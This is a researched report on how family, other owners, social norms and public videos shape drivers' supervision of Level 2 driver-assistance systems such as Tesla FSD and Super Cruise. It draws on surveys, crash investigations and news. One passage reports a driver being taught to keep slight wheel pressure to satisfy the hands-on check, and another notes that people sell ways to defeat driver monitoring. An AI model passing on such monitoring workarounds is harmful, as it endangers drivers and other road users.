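# How social pressure, liability concerns and public reputation shape owners' supervision of driver-assistance systems

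## What Level 2 systems ask of drivers and how drivers fall short

A driver-assistance system does part of the work of driving. The most capable kind in most cars on sale steers the car along its lane and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system. Engineers call this Level 2, or partial, automation. Tesla sells it as Autopilot and as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. General Motors (GM) sells it as Super Cruise, Ford as BlueCruise, and Nissan and its Infiniti brand as ProPILOT Assist.

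Level 2 systems handle most situations but occasionally fail, sometimes without warning. Safety therefore depends on the driver's supervision, which means watching the road and the system's behaviour and being ready to take over in time. Owners may supervise more or less closely because of habits they pick up from relatives, nervous passengers, questions about who would be blamed for a crash, and the reputation they knew the car had before they bought it.

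### Level 2 and Level 3

The level numbers come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 and published by SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 features only warn the driver or help for a moment in an emergency. Level 1 features control steering or speed, and Level 2 features control both.

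Drivers using Level 2 systems "must constantly supervise these support features", according to SAE's summary chart (2021). Under the standard's fuller list of duties, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver decides whether and when to switch the system on, supervises it, intervenes as necessary, and immediately takes over the whole driving task whenever the situation requires it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry body, adds that drivers may need to take control "with or without warning".

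At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, including watching the road, and the person has to drive only when the system signals them to take over. The person gets some time to prepare, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains, whereas a Level 2 driver may get none. A Level 3 driver could read a book or answer email. GM plans to offer this kind of "eyes-off" driving in 2028, according to Motor1's *GM Super Cruise Just Reached A Major Milestone*.

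A system's level indicates who has to watch the road, not how well the car drives, and some Level 2 systems look to owners like a higher level. Super Cruise and BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, which looks like Level 3, but drivers must keep their eyes on the road. FSD (Supervised) can now take a car across a city, which looks more advanced still, but it is also Level 2, and the driver remains responsible.

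### One cycle of supervision

In August 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reported a driver's account of a Tesla that, with FSD on, did not stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly drove into a train. In a hypothetical similar case, a car using a Level 2 system approaches a crossing at 45 miles per hour, about 20 metres a second, and the warning lights start to flash when it is 100 metres away. The driver's job then has five steps.

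1. Watch the road. The driver has to be looking ahead to see the lights at all. Two seconds spent on a phone would use up 40 of the 100 metres.
2. Predict what the system will do. It has always stopped for red traffic lights, so perhaps it will stop for these. The prediction draws on earlier drives, on the car's display, and on whatever other people have told the driver.
3. Detect a mismatch. The car holds its speed. It may be about to brake late, or it may have missed the crossing altogether, and for a moment the two look exactly alike.
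4. Decide whether to wait or step in.
5. Take over, by braking or steering.

Firm but ordinary braking, at 3.5 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 57 metres. That leaves the driver only 43 metres, or roughly two seconds, between seeing the lights and pressing the pedal. An emergency stop at twice that rate increases the available time to about three and a half seconds.

A person driving by hand would brake on seeing the lights. A driver supervising the system must also judge whether it will brake, and can only find out by waiting as the car gets closer. Stepping in early every time is safe, but the owner loses much of the convenience they paid for and never learns whether the car would have stopped. A driver who waits learns more about the system but has less room to brake. The car has no setting for this trade-off, so each driver has to work out when to step in.

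Even attentive drivers can wrongly predict what their system will do. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti vehicles and showed them a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other. Most owners of each brand thought their own car's lane-centering support would stay on in that situation. This was true of the Ford and Nissan systems, but in the Tesla and GM cars of the time, the support switched off when the driver steered. An owner who nudges the wheel to give a truck more room and then relaxes could be in a car that has stopped steering. Researchers use the term mode confusion for mistaking one operating state of the system for another.

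### How the car watches the driver

Carmakers add driver monitoring because drivers' attention drifts. The older method uses sensors in the steering wheel to detect the driver's hands. The newer one uses a camera to judge whether the driver's eyes or head are turned towards the road. Earlier versions of Tesla's FSD called for periodic input at the wheel, while the current one relies on a cabin camera, according to an owners' club president in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

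When the sensors detect a lapse, the car warns the driver, and the warnings escalate if the driver does not respond. Some systems end with a lockout, which switches off the assistance and prevents the driver from restarting it right away. Tesla also counts each forced shut-off as a strike that carries over between drives, and a driver who collects enough strikes loses the feature for some days.

In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reports that around 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users it surveyed said their system had at some point switched off and would not come back on. Some had probably mistaken a brief suspension for a lockout, so the true share is likely lower. A substantial portion of ProPILOT Assist users said they had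 never received an attention reminder. Most drivers who did get reminders found them helpful, though some also found them annoying.

But monitoring covers only the first of the five steps, and only roughly. A wheel sensor registers hands, and a camera registers where the driver's face is pointing. Neither can detect whether the driver has predicted the car's next move correctly or is waiting too long to brake.

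The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examined two crashes from early 2024 in which Fords running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on interstate highways. The crashes killed three people in the other vehicles. The recorded data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the car before impact in either crash. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' over-reliance on the system contributed to both crashes, and that the driver monitoring was ineffective at detecting distraction and missed glances away from the road.

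### Over-reliance, misuse, disuse and trust calibration

Over-reliance means depending on the system more than its reliability warrants, usually by watching less. For example, a commuter whose car has handled the same stretch of highway for months might start reading messages there, and still be reading when traffic ahead stops. The driver is allowed to use the system on that road but is at fault for not watching.

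Misuse is use in ways or places that the instructions rule out, whether or not the driver knows it. A driver who folds their arms for a minute while using ProPILOT Assist, which requires hands on the wheel, is misusing it even if they are watching the road closely. Misuse and over-reliance often occur together, but not always.

Disuse, the opposite failing, means leaving the system off where it would help. A driver whose car once braked hard for no visible reason might switch the assistance off for good, and then steer unaided through four dull hours of motorway. Disuse gets less attention than the other two failings because it produces no dramatic crash reports and is hard to count. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 27% of drivers agreed that they sometimes felt hesitant about activating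 their system, and 41% that they were at times unwilling to hand over control. Some of that reluctance is surely disuse, but the answers don't separate it from good judgement about a bad road, which explains some of it too.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a driver trusts the system and how reliable it is. A well-calibrated driver might let the car follow traffic on a clearly marked highway and put a foot over the brake before a construction zone, where the lane lines end. Calibration applies more to particular functions in particular places than to the car as a whole. The drivers in the same survey seem to have judged functions separately, since 89% trusted their car to keep its speed and distance but only 72% trusted it to stay centered in the lane.

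### What owners report about their own supervision

The best-known figures on how owners regard these systems are now dated. IIHS released them in October 2022, and Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) later published the analysis in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. They surveyed 200 regular users of Super Cruise, 202 of ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Autopilot by phone and online. Among them, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as self-driving. All three groups also said they were more likely to do something unrelated to driving, such as eating or texting, with the system on than off.

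These percentages measure drivers' comfort, not the share who had stopped looking at the road. The gap between brands also cannot be attributed to the technology alone. Both groups of owners were mostly male, but most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and Autopilot owners were younger. The companies had also advertised their systems quite differently.

The survey of 1,260 owners, which ran from August 2023 to March 2024, was larger and had more questions about habits. It covered Autopilot but not FSD.

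| Owners' answers | Autopilot (Tesla) | Super Cruise (GM) | BlueCruise (Ford) | ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System built for long hands-free driving | No | Yes, on some roads | Yes, on some roads | No |
| Thought it allowed 30 seconds or more hands-free | 45% | 34% | 47% | 38% |
| Drove hands-free most or all of the time | 30% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Never drove hands-free | 19% | 25% | 22% | 33% |
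| Preferred to let the system handle things on its own | 76% | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| Used it on every or almost every drive | 74% | 72% | 80% | 86% |

Owners' answers did not mainly reflect the rules of the car they owned. Tesla owners, whose system required hands on the wheel, were more likely than GM owners to believe they could drive hands-free for long periods, even though GM advertises that ability. Reported hands-free habits were nearly the same across all four brands.

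Mueller and colleagues showed the owners a video in which a pickup with a trailer swerved in and out of the next lane. Depending on the group, 73% to 80% said they would have both hands on the wheel, and 3% to 11% said they would have neither. However, around half said they would let the system continue past the pickup without touching a pedal.

Owners in general probably understand their systems less well than the people in this sample. To qualify, people had to find at least one reading, such as the set speed, per question on a picture of an instrument display like their own. As many people failed this test (1,491) as qualified. Some of those who failed may never have used such a system, but any who had were presumably the users who understood it least.

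The results of the 2021 survey by Nordhoff and colleagues are much more reassuring. They kept 1,137 responses collected between November 2020 and January 2021, and around 640 people answered the questions on supervision. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with the statement "I monitor the performance of my partly automated car most of the time" averaged 4.34, while engaging in other activities averaged 2.27. Seven people, about 1%, admitted to sleeping at least occasionally with the system on.

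The difference is partly due to wording, since people can feel comfortable treating a car as self-driving and still, by their own account, keep an eye on it. Recruitment matters too. Nordhoff and colleagues found their drivers at Tesla charging stations, in owners' clubs and online car forums, and among employees of Toyota Motor Europe, so the sample included many enthusiasts and insiders. The order of the survey is also a problem, because many people will give the right answer if they have just read it. Before answering anything, respondents read in a description of partly automated cars that the driver has to supervise and that "Your eyes remain on the road".

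The same survey's comparison of manual and automated driving is more useful than the 4.34. 79% of drivers said they always monitored the road ahead when driving by hand, compared with 62% when the automation was on. A wish to look responsible should raise both numbers, so it can't easily explain the gap. Drivers also reported more texting, eating and looking at the landscape with the automation on. The 2021 survey and the IIHS work differ on how much drivers neglect the road, but in both, the same people watch less and do more of other things when the system is on.

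All of this is self-report. Nobody in these surveys sat in the car or recorded where the drivers looked.

### How much driving is involved

The numbers of cars and miles driven have grown a great deal since those surveys. In October 2026 Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions, up 67% in a year. That count includes people who bought the software outright, some of them years ago (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants*). Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that about half pay monthly, and that the share of new North American deliveries with FSD rose from 55% to 75% in one quarter. Subscription counts don't measure how much people use the system, and the evidence on individual use is mostly anecdotal. One Uber driver in San Francisco, for example, told a reporter that the system did about 95%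 of the work.

GM publishes more about actual use. GM (2026) reports that by April 2026 customers had driven 1 billion hands-free miles in nearly 750,000 vehicles, almost half of them in the previous year. Over 50% of Super Cruise drivers used it weekly and nearly 85% at least monthly. GM puts the average hands-free time per trip at roughly 24 minutes, but its own totals for the year, 7.1 million hours over 28.7 million trips, give about 15. The year's mileage averages well under a thousand miles per equipped car. Many Super Cruise owners therefore supervise in short and fairly infrequent stretches.

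Ford's figures look similar. Mixon (2026), in *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge*, reports 1.22 million equipped vehicles worldwide and an 88% rise in American hands-free miles during 2025. Ford added more than half a million of those vehicles that year, so much of the rise must come from new owners. Over 60% of BlueCruise trips lasted less than 20 minutes, but the number of drives longer than an hour more than doubled, to 1.6 million.

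FSD has covered far more miles than either, nearly 10 billion by April 2026 according to InsideEVs, but none of the company totals shows how closely drivers were watching. Researchers have interviewed Tesla owners about supervision more than any other group, so much of what is known about how other people influence it comes from Tesla owners' own accounts.

The owners' beliefs about hands-free driving suggest that drivers get their idea of the job from sources other than the system's design. One source is the people a driver knows or meets, such as a relative who demonstrates the car, other owners, passengers, or a motorist behind who honks. Another is legal responsibility, since a driver who expects to be held responsible for a crash may have a reason to brake sooner. The third is the reputation of the system and its maker, which can determine how much an owner trusts the car before the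 first drive.

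## How owners learn to supervise from family and other owners

A new owner of a Level 2 system learns to operate it in minutes but also has to learn where it fails, which can take months. Few buyers get much help with that from whoever sold them the car.

Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 American drivers online about the two functions that a Level 2 system combines: lane centering and adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance. Among people who had bought a new car with lane centering, 59% said the seller mentioned the feature, but only 14% recalled hearing about the conditions it needs and 10% about when it might not work as expected. Among used-car buyers, the figures were 43%, 7% and 7%. Of the new-car buyers, 41% heard a favourable opinion of lane centering from the seller, and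 2% heard an unfavourable one.

*Exploring the Learning Strategies of Drivers Using Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 experienced American users of Level 2 systems. Dealers were an important first source of information for these drivers, but what dealers told them varied in quality and timing, and the drivers learned mostly by trial and error.

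Owners learn from the car and from each other. An owner watches a spouse drive, watches a stranger's video or reads a forum thread, and forms an idea of what the system can do, which psychologists call a mental model. Owners use this model to decide where to switch the system on and how closely to supervise it.

Suppose a man sees his wife's car handle a highway merge smoothly on four weekend trips. When he borrows the car, he leaves the system on through the merge and checks the mirror late, if at all. He inferred that the merge was safe, without being told, from those four trips and from how relaxed his wife looked.

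### Seventeen FSD users

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind of learning. Between March and July 2024, the researchers interviewed 17 people aged 27 to 80 who had used Tesla's FSD for at least six months. Sixteen lived in the United States and one in Canada. Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes over Zoom.

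Recruitment was difficult. Reddit's privacy and moderation rules were an obstacle, and only one participant came from the site. Two came from Facebook and three from X, and one of the X users passed on the names of other FSD drivers. The rest came through direct outreach and more referrals. Recruiting through referrals, known as snowball sampling, tends to bring in people who know each other.

The participants were therefore committed users. Fifteen of the 17 reported using FSD at least 90% of the time, four worked or had worked in software, and one was a YouTuber. Anyone who tried FSD for a month, disliked it and cancelled could not have qualified.

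Many participants described starting with almost no guidance from Tesla. "There's no instruction booklet that comes with FSD," one said, adding that anyone could subscribe for $99 a month. Tesla's manuals do describe limits on use, so the complaint was probably that nobody had walked these owners through them. The YouTuber had consulted nothing and learned by letting the car drive and seeing what it did.

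Ten of the 17 participants said they got information from YouTube before they took up FSD. One of the ten also named X, another participant named only X, and the other six were classified as "Other/Self". People recruited through online owner communities are likely to say they learned online, so these counts are weak evidence about owners in general.

Mason and colleagues' much larger survey gives a better idea of how owners usually learn, though it covered simpler systems. Among buyers who had tried to learn about their lane centering, most learned by driving with it. Over 40% used the manual and around 30% looked online. About one in six asked friends or family, roughly as many as asked dealership staff.

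### Learning from a spouse or a colleague

One of the 17 had learned mainly by watching her husband. She said he had used FSD since version 10 and was "very used to it". The study's table of sources lists her under "Other/Self", so that group may include others who learned from family.

A spouse has advantages as a teacher. A husband can demonstrate the system on the roads his wife will drive, and she can ask why he took over at one junction and not at the next. But he learned on earlier versions of the software, and each update can change how the car behaves, so he may teach her habits that suited a version she will never use. Another participant described having to rebuild trust after every update by working out again what the system could and couldn't do.

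Learners also can't easily see how much attention an experienced supervisor is paying. Someone who is following traffic closely and expecting trouble at the next merge looks idle from the passenger seat. A learner may copy the supervisor by resting their hands in their lap, but not pay the same attention.

Colleagues teach in a similar way. For *Exploring Learning Paths*, Mamun and Mueller (2024) interviewed ten FSD users, who all said Tesla had given them minimal help, such as a brief walkthrough or release notes. One had been uneasy about giving up control until a few rides with a colleague or friend who owned a Model X. A colleague also taught this driver to keep slight pressure on the steering wheel, which satisfies the car's check for hands without switching the system off. The driver thus learned how to feel comfortable with the system and keep it running. Another driver compared notes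 with two friends who had bought Teslas at about the same time, but they mostly discussed Autopilot because the friends didn't have FSD.

Families also lend each other cars, often without much explanation. Mason and colleagues surveyed 909 people who had recently borrowed a car from a friend or from a relative outside their household. Among borrowers whose car had lane centering, 65% used it, but only 37% said anyone had mentioned it when they first drove the car. Fewer than one in ten discussed it for five minutes or more, and renters heard even less. The owner was probably often riding along, so some borrowers may have had coaching on the road that the survey didn't record.

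The household member who drives the car may not be the one who talked to the dealer. Mason and colleagues cite interviews with users of driver-assistance systems who had been in crashes or near-crashes. Several had played little part in buying the car because their spouse had arranged it. Those drivers heard any explanation the seller gave of the system's limits second-hand or not at all.

### Warnings from other owners

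Owners also warn each other about the system's faults, which seems to be where they help each other most. Several of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants had heard about phantom braking, in which the car brakes suddenly for no visible reason, before it happened to them. They had also read about hesitant merges and about intersections that the system handled badly. One said that posts and videos "helped know what to look out for" and affected how closely they monitored the car in certain situations.

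One participant described a merge in which the car failed to detect other vehicles coming in, and the driver had to steer out of the way. A driver who has read about such merges can check the next lane before the car starts to move over. Without that knowledge, the driver may mistake the first second or two of the error for normal behaviour.

In two laboratory experiments, reported in *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla*, Mamun and Mueller (2023) trained people with material from FSD owners' forums and then showed them simulated drives. The trained participants were better at anticipating and recognising dangerous situations. Mamun and Mueller suggest that forums may be some of the best training available, because the seller has an interest in hiding the system's limitations.

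The training also lowered people's trust in the system and their willingness to rely on it. That distrust is well calibrated where the system is weak, but it leads to disuse if it spreads to roads the car handles well. The experiments can't show what happens when someone drives home tired, months after reading the warning.

Forum warnings are an incomplete substitute for training. They reach only the owners who look for them, and they cover only what other people noticed and posted. They also go out of date. The YouTuber in Mukherjee and colleagues' study said phantom braking had become less frequent in recent versions, so an owner relying on old threads might expect it too often and be unaware of newer faults.

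Some warnings are hard to act on even when they are current. Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of them Tesla drivers, for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*. One woman cut back on some Autopilot features after reading about a crash that Tesla had blamed on the driver's choice of the shortest following distance. But she used that setting herself, because other drivers where she lived cut into any larger gap. The news report made her more cautious, but she couldn't learn from it which setting was safer on her own roads. An instructor who knew both the system and the area might have been able to tell her.

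### Videos and rare failures

Videos let prospective owners see the system drive before paying for it, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails. One of Mukherjee and colleagues' participants described intersections they had driven through "a hundred times", where the car did the same thing on 98 drives and then "out of the blue" did something different. A viewer who had watched only a few of those drives would probably have seen nothing wrong.

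As an invented example, suppose a manoeuvre such as a left turn across oncoming traffic fails on 1 drive in 100, and each drive is independent of the others. Someone who watches 20 randomly chosen drives has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of seeing no failure. A viewer would have to watch about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. An owner who makes two such drives a day will make 730 in a year and meet about seven failures.

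Random clips would still rule out a very bad system. If the system failed the turn on 1 drive in 5, 20 random drives would all be clean only about 1% of the time.

But people choose what they upload. If an owner posts only the drives that went well, viewers will see 20 clean clips whether the system fails on 1 drive in 100 or 1 in 5, so they can't estimate the failure rate from them. Clips chosen because something went wrong make failures look more common than they are, but they are still more useful to a supervisor because they show where to expect trouble.

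Owners watch videos of the system's failures as well as its successes. One participant had learned from YouTube drivers who were "testing it out", and presumably saw some failures. Other videos give viewers the wrong idea of the driver's job, such as those that owners post of themselves misusing FSD. Electrek (2026) describes these as flooding social media.

### How accurate the picture becomes

Driving the car is supposed to correct what an owner has learned from other people, but it does so slowly. An owner who drives twice a day also makes only 20 drives in the first ten days, with the same 82% chance of seeing no failure on that turn. Many owners decide during those days how much supervision the car needs.

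*Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* (Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) examined what people understand after an even shorter time. Ten people who commuted between Cedar Rapids and Iowa City drove a Tesla Model S for a working week. All of them had cars with adaptive cruise control, but none had used Autopilot before. In two weekend sessions, which included highway practice, the researchers taught them to operate the car and its automated features and checked that they could. The sessions did not cover the situations the researchers later asked about. The drivers were to use Autopilot only on the divided highway between the two cities.

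Nine of the ten then answered interview questions of the form "What does the car do if...?" Eight knew that they should not use the system on icy roads, but only two correctly said that the car's systems could not respond to roundabouts, intersections and red lights. Another two said they didn't know, one thought the car could handle roundabouts and red lights but not intersections, and four thought it could handle all three.

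Every wrong answer overestimated what the car could do. These drivers had learned the controls and had a week of good highway driving, about what an owner gets from a helpful salesperson or spouse. They seem to have assumed that a car so good on the highway would also cope in town.

The sample was tiny and nobody tested the drivers beforehand, so the study can't show whether the week improved or worsened their understanding. Their answers are also out of date for anyone using FSD, which does handle city streets. The more lasting finding is that after a week on one kind of road, most of the drivers had untested beliefs about another.

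Owners understand their cars better with longer experience, but gaps remain. All of Perry and Ammari's participants had owned their cars for at least six months, and they had formed what the researchers call folk theories, informal explanations of why the car behaves as it does. One driver, whose car had swerved around a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes, seemed to be working out which objects it could detect. Another had concluded that the car would avoid only objects that looked like cones. A third believed the car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't detect the road beyond.

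Theories like these are useful because drivers can use them to decide where to take over. But they may be wrong, since the drivers had no explanation from the manufacturer to check them against, and the next large object in the road might not fit the pattern. Phantom braking was even harder to explain, and the driver with the theory about hills had not settled on a reason for the car's latest episode.

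*When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect*, from the American motoring organisation AAA, lists several basic mistaken beliefs about driver-assistance systems, including that they will react to construction cones and other stationary objects in the lane and that they can operate in all weather. Drivers tested in Mason and colleagues' survey had a moderate but incomplete understanding of their systems. New-car buyers rated their understanding higher than used-car buyers did, but scored no better. Sellers had spent more time with the new-car buyers and praised the systems to them more often, which may have raised their confidence more than their knowledge.

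### Whether owners would use better instruction

Manufacturers or dealers could remedy this by teaching the systems' limits properly, and owners say they would welcome it. In Mason and colleagues' survey, 88% wanted to learn about a new car's systems when buying or leasing it, and nearly half of those said they would spend more than 15 minutes doing so.

Mason and colleagues then gave them a chance to do so during the survey, showing 3,582 people a message with a link to educational material. Only 11% clicked, and 4% opened any information about the systems. People who take surveys for pay may be in a hurry to finish, so the figure could well be higher among people collecting a new car. Still, the gap between what people said and did is large enough to suggest that manufacturers are only partly responsible for the lack of training.

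The wording of the message also affected how many people clicked. A neutral message got 14% of people to click, but only 6% clicked when the message included their own score on the test of how well they understood these systems.

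## What owners think other owners do and approve of

Social norms are beliefs about what other people do or approve of. They can affect how an owner supervises a Level 2 system even when the owner has learned nothing new about the car. An owner who knows exactly where the system fails can still look at a phone on the highway because every friend with the same car does. Another might take both hands off the wheel and film it because friends would enjoy the clip.

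*Unpicking 'safety' and 'legality' in deterring phone-use by drivers*, a review of research on phones in ordinary cars, distinguishes two kinds of social norm. Descriptive norms are beliefs about what other people do, which a driver might form by repeatedly seeing other motorists on their phones. Injunctive norms are beliefs about what other people think one should do, such as a driver's belief that their family expects an instant reply to every message.

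People often do things they disapprove of. In British figures that the review cites, 91% of drivers said that using a handheld phone at the wheel was never acceptable, yet about 25% admitted to using one illegally. If the same drivers answered both questions, at least 16% had done something they called unacceptable.

In practice, the effect of norms is hard to separate from the effect of information about the system. Someone who hears that most owners text with FSD on may conclude that texting is normal, or that the system must be good enough to allow it. Figures on how often the system fails might change that person's view of the system without changing the belief that texting is normal.

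### The theory of planned behaviour

Researchers often use the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour (1991) to weigh norms against a driver's other reasons. In this theory, intention depends on attitude (how good or bad the person thinks the behaviour is), subjective norm (the social pressure they perceive) and perceived behavioural control (how confident they are that they can do it). Intention then predicts behaviour. With each of these measured on a numerical scale, the theory becomes two regressions:

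Intention = b0 + b1 × attitude + b2 × norm + b3 × control + error

Behaviour = c0 + c1 × intention + c2 × control + error

The coefficient b2 is the expected difference in intention between two drivers one point apart on the norm scale but with the same attitude and control. The coefficients b1 and b3 have the same meaning for attitude and control, and c1 is the change in behaviour for each extra point of intention. The theory includes c2 because control can affect behaviour directly, for example when a near-miss makes a driver less confident. The constants b0 and c0 are the starting levels, and the error terms cover whatever the survey didn't measure.

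Suppose b2 is 0.3, c1 is half a text message per hour of driving, and an owner's norm score rises from 2 to 5 after they join a group chat of heavy FSD users. The equations predict that the owner's intention will rise by 0.9 and that they will send about 0.45 more messages an hour. But survey data alone can't show that the group chat caused the texting. People who already text at the wheel may seek out others who do, or tell themselves that everybody does it.

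The scores in *Mobile phone applications use while driving in Ukraine* come from drivers' ratings, from 1 to 7, of four statements about the coming week: that they were likely to use a phone while driving, that doing so would be good, that people important to them would want them to, and that they had complete control over it. The third statement measures only approval. A driver who thinks their friends all text at the wheel, but that those friends would rather nobody did, would give it a low score. To measure the descriptive norm, researchers need a separate question about what the friends do.

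Norms can apparently outweigh fear of a crash. Prat and colleagues (2015), cited in the phone-use review, found that younger drivers who saw a greater crash risk in handheld phones were more likely to use them. These drivers believed that their friends were more accepting of phone use than they were and would expect them to join in.

A Level 2 system probably increases a driver's perceived control. Someone who would never type while steering by hand may feel able to when the car is holding its lane, so social pressure that was too weak to influence them in their old car may now be enough to get them to type.

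The theory works less well for unplanned behaviour. Critics have long said that it gives too little weight to impulse and habit, and much poor supervision is impulsive or habitual. It fits an owner who brings a laptop for the commute better than one who glances at a buzzing phone. It doesn't fit the Wyoming Tesla driver who dozed off by accident, as described in *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (Fedore, 2026).

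### What acceptance surveys find

Surveys about new technology use a similar equation with more terms. UTAUT2, the second version of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, predicts people's intention to use a product from how useful, easy and enjoyable they expect it to be, price, habit, social influence, and facilitating conditions such as having the necessary knowledge. Social influence is how much the people who matter to a user support their use of the product.

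*Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance* (Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to survey responses from 9,118 drivers in eight European countries. The survey was part of L3Pilot, an EU-funded project that tested Level 3 cars on public roads. These cars were not yet on sale, so respondents read a description and imagined using one, and the researchers left price and habit out of the model. *User Acceptance of AI in Transport* (Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues) reports a February 2021 follow-up survey of 9,339 drivers in nine countries, including the United States and China.

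| Factor | Effect on intention, eight European countries | Effect on intention, nine countries |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.496 | 0.058 |
| Social influence | 0.393 | 0.297 |
| Usefulness | 0.107 | 0.360 |
| Ease of use | 0.082 (not significant) | Not included |
| Facilitating conditions | −0.095 (not significant) | 0.031 |
| Trust | Not included | 0.245 |
| Willingness to monitor the car and respond to it | Not included | −0.084 |

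These coefficients are standardised, so they can be compared within a column. In the European survey, drivers who scored one standard deviation higher on social influence scored 0.393 standard deviations higher on intention, given equal scores on the other factors. In the model, social influence also raises expected enjoyment (0.561), which in turn raises intention (0.496). The product of these two coefficients adds an indirect effect of about 0.28 to the direct effect of 0.393.

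The large coefficient means that drivers who expected people whose opinions they valued to support their use of such a car were keener to use one. It doesn't mean that most drivers felt pressure, since only about 35% of the Europeans agreed that those people would prefer them to use one, and 39% were neutral.

Both surveys measured people's intention to use Level 3 cars, not how they supervise Level 2 cars. A Level 3 driver may read email while the car drives, so friends who approve of the car are not approving of anything dangerous. The same approval might lead a Level 2 owner to use the system more often without watching any less closely. The follow-up survey came closest to measuring supervision by asking whether people would monitor the car and stop what they were doing when it alerted them. Drivers who were more willing to do so were slightly less keen to use the car. But the model did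 not test whether social influence affects that willingness, which is the link that matters most for supervision.

The figures are also less reliable than the sample sizes suggest. Enjoyment fell from the strongest factor to one of the weakest between the two surveys, partly because the researchers changed the questions and their assumptions about how the factors affect one another. Social influence was more stable, but the European survey measured it by other people's approval, while the follow-up measured it by status and by whether the person would be proud to own the car, which is close to asking whether they want one. The European model accounted for 88% of the variation in intention, which is suspiciously high for a survey about a hypothetical purchase. Much of that fit probably comes from people who liked the idea agreeing with every favourable statement about it.

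None of the social-influence questions in either survey was about what other drivers do, so they provide almost no evidence on descriptive norms, which an owner would pick up from watching other people's clips.

### Norms and secondary tasks under Level 2

Few studies appear to measure norms and distraction together in Level 2 cars. Most of the work on norms concerns phone use in ordinary cars. For example, *Mobile phone use intention while driving among public service vehicle drivers* lists possible reasons for phone use that include approval from people close to the driver and the expectation that drivers will return calls at once. These reasons probably also apply to Tesla drivers, but it is unclear how strongly, because the car changes both the effort of driving and the apparent risk.

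*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* tracked what drivers did over several weeks, both with the automation on and while driving by hand. Drivers texted little in the first week and much more after that. A change in norms probably doesn't explain the increase, because little about a driver's friends changes in a week. The drivers more likely grew comfortable with the car or stopped thinking about being recorded. A similar study could test the effect of norms by asking drivers at the start how many other owners they thought texted with the system on, and whether their friends would mind if they did.

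### Misuse in public view

In 2025 the YouTube chef Landon Bridges appeared on the comedian Bert Kreischer's podcast and, as another round of drinks arrived, called a Tesla with Autopilot the year's best "game-changer". Kreischer, pretending to slur, asked if it worked like "Tesla get me home?" Bridges said yes, and that the driver only had to look forward. Jalopnik's *Whatever These Drunk Podcasters Think, No, Tesla Autopilot Isn't Your Designated Driver* condemned the exchange, but on the podcast Kreischer laughed and said he was getting a Tesla, and another person there said he absolutely had to. A listener could conclude that people use Autopilot to get home drunk and that others find it funny.

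Some Tesla owners post videos of themselves not watching the road. Electrek's *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (2026) describes clips of drivers sleeping, playing video games, watching live television and typing on a laptop. One clip of a sleeping driver is captioned "The life of a Tesla owner with FSD", as though this were typical of owners. Some people brag about defeating the driver monitoring, and others sell ways to do it. Electrek says owners used to hide such behavior and now film it for clout, but the article gives no figures showing a change.

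Some of the drivers in these videos did not choose to be filmed. In August 2025, motorists in slow traffic in Oakland filmed a woman who seemed to be dozing against a pillow in a moving Tesla (The Star, *Sleeping at 104.6kph?*, 2025). In May 2026, a woman in California posted footage of a Cybertruck driver who appeared to be asleep, with a caption calling him "another Tesla owner asleep at the wheel" (Fox 5 NY, *Is this Cybertruck driver asleep at the wheel?*, 2026). She was presumably mocking him, but "another" also implies that this is common.

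*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that an NBC News search found 43 videos of sleeping Tesla drivers, 17 of them from 2026, and 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner who naps with FSD on told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved.

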